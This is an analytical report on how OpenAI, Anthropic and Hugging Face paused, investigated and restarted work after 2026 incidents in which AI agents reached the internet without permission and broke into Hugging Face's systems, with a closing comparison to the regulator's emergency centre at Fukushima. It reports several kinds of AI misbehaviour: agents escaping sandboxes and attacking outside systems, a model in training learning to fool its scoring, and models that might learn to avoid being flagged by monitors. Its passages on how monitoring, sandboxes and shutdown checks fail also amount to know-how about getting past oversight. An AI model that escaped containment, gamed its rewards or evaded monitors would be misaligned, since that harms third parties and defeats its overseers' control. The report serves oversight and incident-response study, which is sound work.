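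OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The model in the September incident wasn't supposed to have internet access either, and worked from a stored copy of the web, so OpenAI changed its enforcement more than its policy. It added blocks at two independent layers and says either one would have prevented the September access. If one configuration mistake opened both, they would still fail together (a common-cause failure). *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also describes offline environments and using OpenAI's strongest models to attack their boundaries.

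OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors, according to the company's summary of the tests, quoted by The Tribune. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. If an agent used one of these easy routes, OpenAI would again depend on someone or something stopping the run after the alert, which is what failed in September. The company says it improved its shutdown systems before restarting. It could test them convincingly by triggering an alert on a live run without telling the staff on duty, and timing how long the run takes to stop.

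The number of flaws repaired says little about how many are left. One way to estimate the remainder is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. If each team finds ten flaws and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is

10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20.

The teams have found 15 different flaws between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that the teams search independently, but two teams of agents running on the same model are likely to find the same flaws. If eight of each team's ten flaws are the same, the estimated total falls to 12.5. The teams have then found 12, so almost none seem to be left, even if the true number is still 20. Agents test quickly and don't tire, but a decision to restart that relies on their tests also needs some human testers, or agents built on a different developer's model.

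### Anthropic stops its outside testers

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The outside company that ran the test environment had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

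Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, explains that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents, and briefly paused internal ones too. Outside evaluations are critical to oversight because outside evaluators are among the few people who can tell an AI developer before release that a model is more dangerous than the developer thinks. Anthropic had argued in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that independent evaluations of safeguards become more important as AI advances.

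Stopping the evaluations was still reasonable, because the harm had happened during them and Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. But a continuity plan would have covered what should replace the tests in the meantime. Most of Anthropic's other training seems to have continued, so its models may have been improving while outsiders couldn't measure their hacking ability. The post doesn't mention two possible fallbacks. Anthropic could have let evaluators continue with tests that need no internet connection, in an environment that someone had checked first, or it could have promised not to release any model until the testing had caught up.

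Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations with new software that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment. The software blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluations also resumed, on condition that partners follow a set of rules. Anthropic gives no start or end date for either pause, but both were over by 31 August.

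Under those rules, evaluators run cyber tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the setup before every evaluation. Before the test, they have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope watches the model and ends the test if the model goes outside that scope.

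One rule is that evaluators should tell a model "you should not access the internet" rather than "you do not have internet access". In the July incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt whether the systems they found were real. The instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access, whereas a false description can excuse the model's mistake.

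These are sensible rules, although they give the company under evaluation more say over how its evaluators work. Anthropic wants to decide with evaluators, case by case, whether a test of an unreleased model may use the internet. That protects third parties, but it could make some dangerous abilities harder for outsiders to measure. A government institute can object more easily than a small company that depends on Anthropic for access.

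### Anthropic's paused training and its moved staff

Anthropic also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An *environment* here is a training task together with the software that scores the model's attempts. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending a better version of the detection software.

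That software is harder to build for training than for evaluations. If a model loses reward whenever the software flags it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged instead of to behave. Anthropic says it modified the software to avoid giving models that incentive, but doesn't describe the change in detail.

Anthropic had already stopped and restarted training before the summer. In February it saw signs that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to fool its scoring. It threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier saved version and changed the training environments before continuing. This only works if staff notice the problem while a clean version still exists. OpenAI gave up its September model altogether, which loses more work but doesn't require anyone to judge when the bad behaviour began.

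In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and it had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments. They had to repair and recertify each flagged environment before using it in another training run.

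The April process had clearer restart conditions than any of the summer pauses, but it still let some flawed environments through. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake on 27 June. Both cases suggest that an organisation should regularly recheck dismissed alerts and count how many were real.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers rotated out of training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. According to Anthropic's post, the transfer was part of a company-wide security effort that began in early April, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as part of the response to the July incidents. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old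 work, and most had done so by early summer.

The 150 engineers had already spent months improving Anthropic's defences when the incidents happened, so their transfer wasn't an emergency response. Anthropic says their work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had protected its own systems well enough that it doesn't count them as a cause of the incidents, in which it lost control of its models on someone else's systems.

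Anthropic announced a further delay to training on 30 November, which it says no incident caused.

### Who approved the restarts, and who could check them

OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September don't say which person, role or committee allowed work to resume, and neither do the press accounts of the October restart. Anthropic's post says only that "we" resumed.

| Restart | Named approver | What the company published | What outsiders could check |
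|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's large training run, 28 August | None | Its requirements beforehand; test results for Astra four days later | An earlier version of the monitoring |
| OpenAI's frontier training, 1 October | None in press accounts | An account of the tests and repairs, 22 days later | Flaws in public software such as Brotli |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, by 31 August | None | The new safeguards and the rules for partners | Partners could check their own test environments |
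| Anthropic's riskier training, by 31 August | None | A general description of what had resumed | Nothing yet; a review by METR was planned |

It isn't clear that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers a decision to restart a training run, so it may not establish who approves one. OpenAI says its processes for assessing risk apply to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, where the risk is that a model gets around its oversight. A training run isn't obviously either kind of deployment.

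Naming the person who approved a restart would matter even if the public had no right to question them. If the head of research approves it, the person responsible for the training schedule is also judging whether it's safe to continue. Letting the head of security refuse a restart gives that power to at least one person whose job doesn't depend on finishing the model. Outsiders can't tell which of these arrangements either company used.

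The outside review of OpenAI was deeper than usual but came too early to check its restarts. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had a researcher working at OpenAI with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. On 22 October they reported that they had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and hadn't verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made.

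OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They agreed to these terms for a pilot and expect more openness in future. It may be reasonable to keep some details private, since a full description of a weakness could help an attacker. Without those details, the public version could still give the number of weaknesses the reviewers found, how serious they were and how many of the fixes outsiders had tested.

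OpenAI has a similar defence for publishing its technical account in October, 22 days after the restart. Software makers needed time to correct their products before OpenAI described the flaws. But that was no reason to delay announcing, on 1 October, that training had resumed, who had approved it and which tests that person had relied on.

### Resuming or waiting

The best argument for resuming is that much safety research, including an experiment described in Anthropic's post, can't be done without running models. Anthropic's researchers suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to the summer's incidents, so they trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible and tested it in simulated versions of the incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of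 Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a related argument from an earlier, smaller pause. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that gradual use teaches lessons that testing before release can't. It published this on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that learning from use can cause serious harm when the limits on use fail.

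The need for safety research supports some restarts much better than others. In Anthropic's experiment, another model simulated the responses of all the tools, so the misbehaving model couldn't affect real systems during those tests. OpenAI's decoy tests of Astra also ran in a simulation. Such work can resume early, and OpenAI's decision to move safety workloads first shows that a developer can restart it while its largest training run stays paused. The need for safety research therefore doesn't, on its own, justify restarting the large run on 28 August.

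A defender of that restart could reply that safety findings don't always carry over from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in more than half of its tests, while Astra attacked them in none, so tests on Sol would have given a badly wrong picture of Astra. On this view, developers have to train the next model to learn how to control it. The argument has some merit as a reason to train the next model at some point, but it gives little guidance on how soon. A developer could also use it to justify any training run.

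Those who would have waited longer can point to the September incident, which came 23 days after the large run restarted and exposed a gap in the network controls and a stop mechanism that failed. OpenAI also didn't yet know everything its agents had done over the summer, so it couldn't be sure that it had fixed the cause. It was still reviewing the incidents on government websites four weeks after the restart, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

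However, the September incident was small, and OpenAI caught it with its new monitoring far sooner than it had caught the July intrusion. Some weaknesses show up only when the system is running, so a longer pause in August might just have postponed the incident. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so the company seems to regard pauses as a normal part of developing AI.

Much of the disagreement is about what the extra time would be for. Waiting produces evidence only if the time is used for something such as having an outside group test the repairs or holding a drill in which staff have to stop a real run. A developer that waits alone also falls behind the others. Anthropic says it would like the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together as soon as possible, which would reduce that disadvantage.

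The outside check might not have taken long. METR and Redwood's pilot took three weeks to cover a large monitoring system that they had to learn from scratch. Checking a known list of repairs should be quicker. Even if it had taken three weeks, OpenAI could have had its September repairs tested and resumed training at about the time it published its account of them.

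## How Hugging Face investigated and rebuilt its systems

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July 2026, a week before it learned that they were OpenAI's agents. During that week it had to decide what to rebuild, which credentials to replace and what to tell its users, without knowing what the intruders wanted.

Hugging Face has published two accounts of the incident, *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a much longer forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, also released a review on 27 July, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). It draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders, who also reviewed the text, so it only weakly confirms the company's version.

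### Detecting the intrusion

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort alerts from its security software. Hugging Face says this system found the intrusion by connecting separate signals. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the review, writes for the security training organisation SANS that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

A rough calculation shows why connecting them helps. Suppose the odds that an intruder is present on a given day are 1 to 10,000, and each weak signal is twice as likely with an intruder as without one. One signal raises the odds only to 2 to 10,000, which is no reason to wake anybody. Fourteen independent signals raise them to

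2^14 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.6,

or a probability of about 62%. The signals do have to be independent, because a single faulty script could produce all fourteen.

Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and systems. Legitimate software has no reason to use them, so even a single use is strong evidence of an intruder, and agents have trouble telling the fakes from real ones.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but slowly. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents first extracted secrets from the company early on Saturday 11 July. *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox* dates the cut-off to Monday 13 July, which gave the intruders about two days. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure of four days probably counts from 9 July, when Hugging Face's replay of the incident begins with the agents still in another company's sandbox. Hugging Face says it has since improved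 its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend alerts used to take longer to reach someone.

### Replacing credentials and warning users

By 16 July, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws that let the intruders in and replaced the credentials it knew they had reached. It had also begun replacing others as a precaution. A copied credential looks the same as an untouched one, so a responder who replaces only those with signs of theft will probably miss some. However, any service still using an old credential stops working until someone updates it.

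Because Hugging Face had replaced its credentials early, it could tell OpenAI on 20 July that it had already revoked the stolen credentials OpenAI was warning it about. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI realized from this answer that the two companies were investigating the same incident. If Hugging Face had waited to learn who the attacker was, those credentials would have stayed valid for at least four more days.

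In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face told users that intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and advised them to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It said it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but didn't know which model the system used. It had reported the incident to the police and brought in outside forensic specialists.

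Hugging Face published its first notice three days after containment, when its account was still incomplete. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers the notice's level of certainty correct for that stage. It advised users to replace their tokens, which they could do straight away, and nothing found later would have made that advice wrong.

### What the responders learned afterwards

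The timeline of 27 July reconstructs about 17,600 of the intruding agents' actions and gives a firmer account of what they reached. Schneier (2026) quotes this account in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also read operational records of search queries. Their choice of datasets made sense once Hugging Face knew that they had been taking a hacking test.

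OpenAI contributed to the timeline. By 29 July, its outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping it check its understanding of what the models had done inside Hugging Face's network. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with the short update OpenAI published alongside it. OpenAI published its technical report 30 days after the timeline.

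Accounts still differ on some details. Lee reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents took no user data, which is a stronger claim than the timeline supports. Logs can show that someone opened a dataset, but it is much harder to prove that no one copied it out. Dubach makes this point about several of the company's findings, noting that the company could have found no bulk extraction in the logs it reviewed even if some data was taken. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a Register article, adds that the Cloud Security Alliance counted three partial datasets containing CyberGym solutions. Both counts may be right if the other two datasets contained only the challenges.

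Hugging Face writes about "the agent", but METR counted about 700 agents. A victim sees only the traffic that reaches its own systems, so it can't easily tell how many agents are involved or whether the operator has stopped them. It therefore has to assume they could come back.

### Rebuilding what might be clean

Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images (stored copies of a machine's software, used to set up new machines), according to Lee. He doesn't say in his summary whether he means a third of the machines or of the services, or how long the work took.

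The company rebuilt so much because the evidence was ambiguous. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code all over its systems, and the code looked very much like *rootkits*, programs that hide an intruder's continuing access. Red Sky Alliance reports that responders rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

Learning about the benchmark on 20 July would have explained much of what was left behind, but it wouldn't have shown that a given machine was safe, because a machine can contain both harmless test code and a real back door. Waiting for further activity wouldn't have shown this either. The Cloud Security Alliance's review describes a day of quiet before the most intense activity, so quiet didn't necessarily mean the intruder had left.

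Closer examination sounds like the careful option, but it works badly across many machines. Take an invented case with 300 suspicious machines, 30 of which contain a real back door. If analysts recognise a back door 95% of the time, the chance that they wrongly pass at least one machine is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79.

Suppose 30 of 300 machines are compromised. Even if investigators have a 99% chance of recognising each one, the chance of missing at least one is about 26%, and one missed machine may be enough for the intruder to return. Rebuilding all 300 means rebuilding 270 machines unnecessarily. But if an automated rebuild takes 20 minutes and a proper examination takes an analyst a day, rebuilding is faster as well as safer.

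Wiping a machine destroys the evidence on it unless someone copies the disk first, but copying hundreds of disks slows the recovery. A reasonable compromise is to copy the disks of all the machines that intruders certainly controlled and of a sample of those they may have controlled.

Rebuilding also works only if the images are clean. Hugging Face says it verified its container images and published packages. Dubach cautions that the intruders may have been able to alter a package even if no unauthorised one shipped. But a rebuild depends on whether anyone did alter the images, which a company can check by comparing them with copies it keeps offline.

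The order of work also matters, because a rebuilt machine is no safer than the old one if the original flaw is still open or the intruder still has a valid password. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within two days of the company's own rebuild in July.

Hugging Face could replace a server from a clean image without proving that it was compromised, but no clean image existed for the models and datasets that other people had uploaded, so for those it had to rely on finding no evidence of tampering. An AI developer that suspects an intruder has altered a model in training is in the same position and has to go back to an earlier saved version, much as Anthropic did in February for a different reason.

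### Why the responders changed models

Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was "impractical". If each action took two minutes, the job would take 587 hours, or about a week and a half for ten analysts. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days, which is plausible given these numbers.

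Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, using the suppliers' online services. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack material, and the suppliers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. There was no outage, and Hugging Face doesn't report that any supplier closed its account.

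Hugging Face says that requests were blocked, while Lee and the Cloud Security Alliance write that the models refused. The remedy depends on which happened. A supplier can switch off a separate filter for a customer it trusts, but if the supplier trained the model itself to refuse, the customer probably needs a different model.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to analyse logs, although some press accounts describe this as using one AI to fight another.

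Hugging Face gained a second advantage by running the model itself, because the logs referred to stolen credentials and none of that data left the company's systems. The attacking agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI sells access to its models, so a victim that sent it the logs for analysis would have given evidence, and possibly working passwords, to the company whose agents had attacked it. Responders can't rule out their own model supplier until they know who is responsible for an attack.

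The analysis can also go wrong. The agents left thousands of lines of incoherent text in the logs, and the Cloud Security Alliance advises using AI to filter out such invented evidence before it reaches an analyst. But the analysing model may add its own mistakes, as METR found when it used agents to read OpenAI's transcripts. People can check a random sample of the results. As with OpenAI's decoy tests, though, even if 100 sampled entries were all correct, the error rate could still be nearly 3%, or about 500 wrong entries in this timeline.

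### Keeping a spare model ready

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an incident. This advice suits the company's business of hosting open-weight models. The Cloud Security Alliance's security executives reached the same conclusion, but they were reasoning from the same incident.

Responders may need a spare model for reasons other than safety filters. A supplier can have an outage or withdraw a model after an incident of its own, and a customer can reach its spending limit when it suddenly has 17,000 events to analyse. If one supplier provides both the tool that sorts alerts and the tool that investigates them, responders can lose both at once.

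Adding a second commercial supplier helps with outages but not necessarily with refusals. Hugging Face refers to blocked requests at "providers", so having more than one apparently didn't help. This was a common-cause failure, because the suppliers had similar rules for the same good reason. An open-weight model on the responder's own hardware has different weaknesses. It may be less capable, and it needs expensive computers. A commenter on Hugging Face's post asked what smaller organisations without such machines are supposed to do. They could share a prepared system with others in their industry, or pay a security firm to keep one ready, as long as the firm runs the model itself.

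The backup model also shouldn't run on the systems it may have to investigate. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, and a backup model on those machines would have been unavailable or untrustworthy when the team needed it. It would be sensible to keep the model on separate hardware with separate passwords, and to give it a copy of the logs but no access to the live systems.

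Organisations need to test their fallback model as well as keep a copy of it. The Cloud Security Alliance wants them to confirm within a month that their AI tools, including an open-weight fallback, can analyse malicious code during a live response. Within three months, they should rehearse an incident in which the main model refuses to help. In Lee's words, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." One test is to run the fallback model on logs from an old incident that people have already analysed, then record what it misses and how long it takes.

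### Limits that also restrain attackers

Suppliers have a good reason to block this kind of request. An attacker who wants to use a piece of attack code could claim to be investigating a break-in to get a model to explain it. Hugging Face says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

In this incident the limits hindered the defenders but not the attackers, because OpenAI had run its agents without the usual safeguards. This makes the incident a poor case for judging the limits in general. Post-mortems also leave out the cases where a criminal gives up because a commercial model refuses to help.

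The trade-off depends largely on how much better commercial models are than open-weight ones. When the gap is small, refusals do little to hinder attackers or prepared defenders, because both can use an open-weight model instead. As the gap grows, refusals hinder both groups more, which strengthens the case for limits and also for exempting defenders from them.

Suppliers have begun to do this by checking who is asking. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* points to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, two programmes that restrict the companies' most capable hacking models to approved users. Approval lets a defender use a stronger model without opening it to everyone, though a stolen account could give an attacker the same access. Approval takes time, so an organisation has to apply before an incident. Once approved,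 it should test the account with some real attack logs, because the filter can still block an approved customer's requests.

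## The Fukushima accident and the loss of the regulator's emergency centre

In March 2011 Japan's nuclear regulator abandoned its emergency centre because of the accident it was meant to manage. An earthquake on 11 March cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded the plant and knocked out its backup supply. Three reactors lost their cooling, and their fuel overheated and broke down. The earthquake also damaged the regulator's centre, about 5 km away, and the centre's staff left the area four days later.

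The regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of Japan's industry ministry, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant. The fullest account of the centre comes from a government-appointed investigation committee, which interviewed 772 people and published its findings in December 2011 and July 2012 (Investigation Committee, *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, 2012).

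### The planned role of the off-site centre

After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, Japan passed a law requiring an emergency centre within 20 km of every nuclear power station. The Investigation Committee's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the interim report, describes the plan for Fukushima. A single centre in the town of Okuma served both Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, 12 km away. In an emergency, NISA, other ministries, the prefecture, six nearby towns and TEPCO would send people there. To prevent confusion, the centre would be the only place in the area that compiled information.

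The centre had a video link to Tokyo, a system that received live data from the reactors and another that forecast where radiation would spread. A deputy industry minister would travel from Tokyo to lead the centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in its technical study of the accident that once the centre was running, the prime minister would delegate some of his powers to the deputy minister, including those over evacuation and contaminated food.

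Inspectors and local officials can quickly reach an emergency centre close to the plant, and its staff can measure radiation where people live. But the centre in Okuma was close enough to the plant for one earthquake to damage both, and for a serious radioactive release to reach the centre.

### Power, telephones and people

The earthquake struck at 14:46 and cut the centre's mains power. Its emergency generators started, but the shaking had broken the pump that drew fuel from the main tank. The generators stopped when the small reserve tank ran dry, and almost everyone moved to a radiation monitoring office next door. Power came back at about 01:00 on 12 March, and staff returned a little after 03:00.

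Communications took much longer to recover. The government's dedicated line failed at 16:43 on the first day, cutting off the video link, email, reactor data and radiation forecasts. The ordinary telephones were congested, and they stopped working at noon the next day because the batteries at the telephone company's local base station had run out.

That left six satellite phones. Officials had moved a seventh to the prefectural government's office before the earthquake. One of the six had a poor connection, and two were in vehicles parked outdoors, where rising radiation made them unusable. The staff relied on the other three, which were slow and could carry little data.

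The deputy minister, Motohisa Ikeda, set out by car at about 17:00 but couldn't get out of Tokyo because of the traffic. He took a military helicopter at 21:03 and arrived at around midnight, nine hours after the earthquake. Of the six towns, only Okuma sent anyone, because the others were dealing with the tsunami and evacuating residents. The health ministry didn't send the person who was to lead the medical team until 21 March. This was a common-cause failure, in which the earthquake broke the equipment and also delayed or occupied the people who should have been using it.

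The planners had also assumed a smaller accident. The centre's maps covered only the area within 10 km of the two plants. When the government extended the evacuation to 20 km on the evening of 12 March, the staff responsible for residents' safety couldn't mark the boundary or give the towns definite answers.

Before dawn on 12 March, TEPCO connected the centre to the company's video conferencing system, which worked and carried information from the plant. But the centre's staff could pass this information to NISA in Tokyo only over the slow satellite phones.

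### Radiation and the move on 15 March

The building had no filters to keep radioactive material out of its air. In February 2009 another ministry had warned NISA that several off-site centres, including this one, lacked such protection. NISA drew up a policy on airtightness and access to the buildings but installed nothing.

The NISA official responsible later gave the committee four reasons for not installing filters. The warning hadn't explicitly asked for them, the concrete walls would block much of the radiation, and ordinary filters can't catch everything. NISA also expected a radioactive cloud to pass quickly, so staff could switch off the ventilation until it had gone. This last assumption suits one short release, but at Daiichi several reactors were in trouble for days.

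The concrete worked better than the committee first believed. Its interim report relied on witnesses who remembered 100 to 200 microsieverts an hour indoors on the morning of 15 March (a sievert is the unit of radiation dose). In its final report, the Investigation Committee corrected this to about 15 indoors, compared with 1,870 outdoors. The government later used a dose of 20 millisieverts, or 20,000 microsieverts, as its criterion for relocating residents. At a constant rate, someone would reach that dose in

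20,000 ÷ 1,870 ≈ 11 hours outdoors, or

20,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 1,333 hours indoors, which is about eight weeks.

The calculation leaves out radioactive material that people breathe in, which filters are meant to remove. Even so, indoor radiation alone probably wasn't enough to close the centre within days. The staff also had to go outside, and from about 13 March they were running short of food, water and fuel. The building had been inside the evacuation area since early on 12 March, and deliveries there stopped as the area grew.

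On the evening of 14 March Ikeda told his staff to prepare to leave. His minister, Banri Kaieda, withheld approval because he thought the centre should stay until all civilians had left the area. He gave way the next morning, after a sound like an explosion at the plant at about 06:00. The move began at around 11:00. At 11:30 members of the medical team who had been looking after patients at Futaba Hospital in Okuma left before soldiers had finished moving the patients out. Kaieda's condition was sensible, and its failure shows why a plan for moving an emergency centre has to say who will take over the care of people it is already looking after.

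The centre had operated in its own building for about 80 hours since reopening. Under US federal rules, an alternate site should be able to operate for 30 days.

The plan named a backup site, a government complex in Minamisoma, but officials were already using it to respond to the earthquake and tsunami, and radiation was rising there too. The IAEA's *Response to the nuclear emergency*, a chapter of the report that Japan submitted to the agency, names the city hall as the backup but gives the same reason for not using it. The staff went to the prefectural government's offices in Fukushima City instead, and communications improved. The Minamisoma site was not reserved for nuclear accidents alone, and a planner can find this kind of conflict beforehand by checking which other emergency plans list the same building.

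### The inspectors at the plant

NISA kept resident inspectors at each plant. When the earthquake struck, all seven of Daiichi's inspectors were on site, along with another NISA employee. Three went to open the off-site centre. The other five stayed in TEPCO's earthquake-isolated building and reported to NISA.

NISA's inspectors at the plant used a satellite phone in a vehicle parked outside. Rising radiation made the vehicle hard to reach, and at about 05:00 on 12 March the inspectors left for the off-site centre with the consent of a NISA official in Tokyo. When the building around reactor 1 exploded ten and a half hours later, NISA had no inspectors at the plant.

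Kaieda then ordered NISA staff to the plant to supervise the pumping of water into the reactors, and four of the inspectors returned at about 07:40 on 13 March. They took a room next to TEPCO's emergency room, where TEPCO gave them sheets of plant data. They reported the figures to the centre on phones borrowed from TEPCO, and the centre relayed them to Tokyo about once an hour. The inspectors never left the building to check the pumping.

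On 14 March the building around reactor 3 exploded and conditions at reactor 2 worsened. The inspectors asked the off-site centre whether they should leave. They received no clear answer and left on their own initiative at about 17:00. Regular shifts resumed on 22 March, with inspectors split between the plant and a base outside it.

Blaming four people for staying indoors in those conditions would be unfair, but they gave NISA very little independent supervision because they relied on TEPCO for both their data and their telephones. The reviewers from METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI in much the same way in 2026.

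At Daini, two inspectors stayed in the plant's isolated building throughout. NISA could have made the inspectors at Daiichi more likely to stay by keeping a phone inside the building instead of in a car, and by giving them their own instruments. It could also have written down the radiation level at which they should leave and who would then take over.

### A delegation that nobody completed

The off-site centre never formally received the prime minister's powers, so its head could run his own office but couldn't give instructions to the towns.

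On 11 March NISA drafted the announcement of the delegation, a step the government had practised in its drill every year. Its officials took the draft when they went to ask the prime minister, Naoto Kan, to declare a nuclear emergency, but they didn't ask him to approve the draft. They emailed it to his office, and nobody mentioned it at the first meeting of the national headquarters that evening.

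Staff at the centre repeatedly asked NISA whether the delegation had gone through and never got a definite answer. They eventually assumed it had, and made decisions about evacuation and other measures on that basis. The committee found that NISA should have known the procedure was incomplete, and that it had done nothing to finish it.

If the law had made the delegation automatic when the prime minister declared an emergency, it would have taken effect at 19:03 on 11 March, when the centre's leader was still in Tokyo and its other staff had lost most of their communications. It would be safer to transfer authority once the receiving office reports that it is ready, and to take it back if the office stops answering. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described an arrangement that follows the first half of this rule, in which its site team takes over managing the response once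 it is in place.

At 20:50 on 11 March, the governor of Fukushima told people within 2 km of the plant to leave, 33 minutes before the prime minister ordered an evacuation out to 3 km. Such local powers are a useful fallback, although residents may receive conflicting instructions when two authorities give orders at once.

### Decisions move to Tokyo

At about 02:00 on 12 March, Kan concluded that the off-site centre wasn't functioning properly and that his office would have to make many decisions itself. By then, officials in Tokyo were working in several places, with very different access to information.

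| Place | Who worked there | How they heard about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| NISA's emergency centre | Staff of the national nuclear headquarters | TEPCO employees telephoned their head office; no video link until 31 March |
| Crisis centre beneath the prime minister's office | Senior officials from the ministries | Jammed fax lines and no ordinary mobile phone service; shared documents online from the first evening |
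| Rooms on the mezzanine and fifth floor of the same building | Kan, ministers and advisers | TEPCO executives' mobile phones and direct calls to the plant |
| TEPCO's head office | The company's response team | Live video link to the plant |

The people with the most authority therefore had some of the worst information. Ministers and the TEPCO executives advising them first learned of the explosion at reactor 1 from television. Almost nobody at NISA's emergency centre realised that TEPCO had a live video link, and NISA didn't send anyone to the company's head office to use it.

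Advice from the prime minister's office usually reached Masao Yoshida, the head of the plant, after he had already decided what to do. In a few cases, including one about pumping fresh water into reactor 3, the advice contradicted his judgement and that of his head office, but they followed it. Senior people can unintentionally override a better-informed operator, who may take their suggestions as orders. A continuity plan can reduce this risk by stating who decides what and by requiring anyone who gives advice to say that it is only advice.

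Kan also flew to the plant on the morning of 12 March to talk to Yoshida in person. He could have obtained the same information through a video terminal with less effort.

Officials solved much of the communication problem on 15 March, when Kan and TEPCO's president agreed to set up a joint headquarters at the company's head office, where ministers could use the video link. Participants told the committee that communication became smoother. The headquarters had no legal standing, and it put the government's decision-makers inside the company they regulated. The move was probably worth making in the emergency, but a regulator that works from an operator's offices needs some staff elsewhere to keep checking the operator's account.

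The government also reassigned radiation monitoring. According to the Investigation Committee, crews working from the off-site centre could not do enough of it, and from around 13 March the prime minister's advisers pressed the science ministry to act nationally. On 16 March the ministry took charge of the measurements, and a separate safety commission took charge of interpreting them. Officials could reassign the work without waiting for the centre to recover because the ministry had its own measuring vehicles and staff.

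### The building that kept working

Within about 15 minutes of the earthquake, some 400 TEPCO employees had gathered in the isolated building at Daiichi. TEPCO had adopted this design after an earlier earthquake disrupted the emergency response at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Yoshida ran the response from the building's emergency room, which kept its video link to head office and was closer to the reactors than the centre the regulators had to abandon.

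People in a working building could still lack accurate information. Operators in the control room of reactors 1 and 2 suspected that an emergency cooling system on reactor 1 had stopped. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), an independent ten-year review, found that this suspicion didn't reach the emergency room as the control room's shared view. Yoshida also needed time to find out what crews elsewhere on the site were doing.

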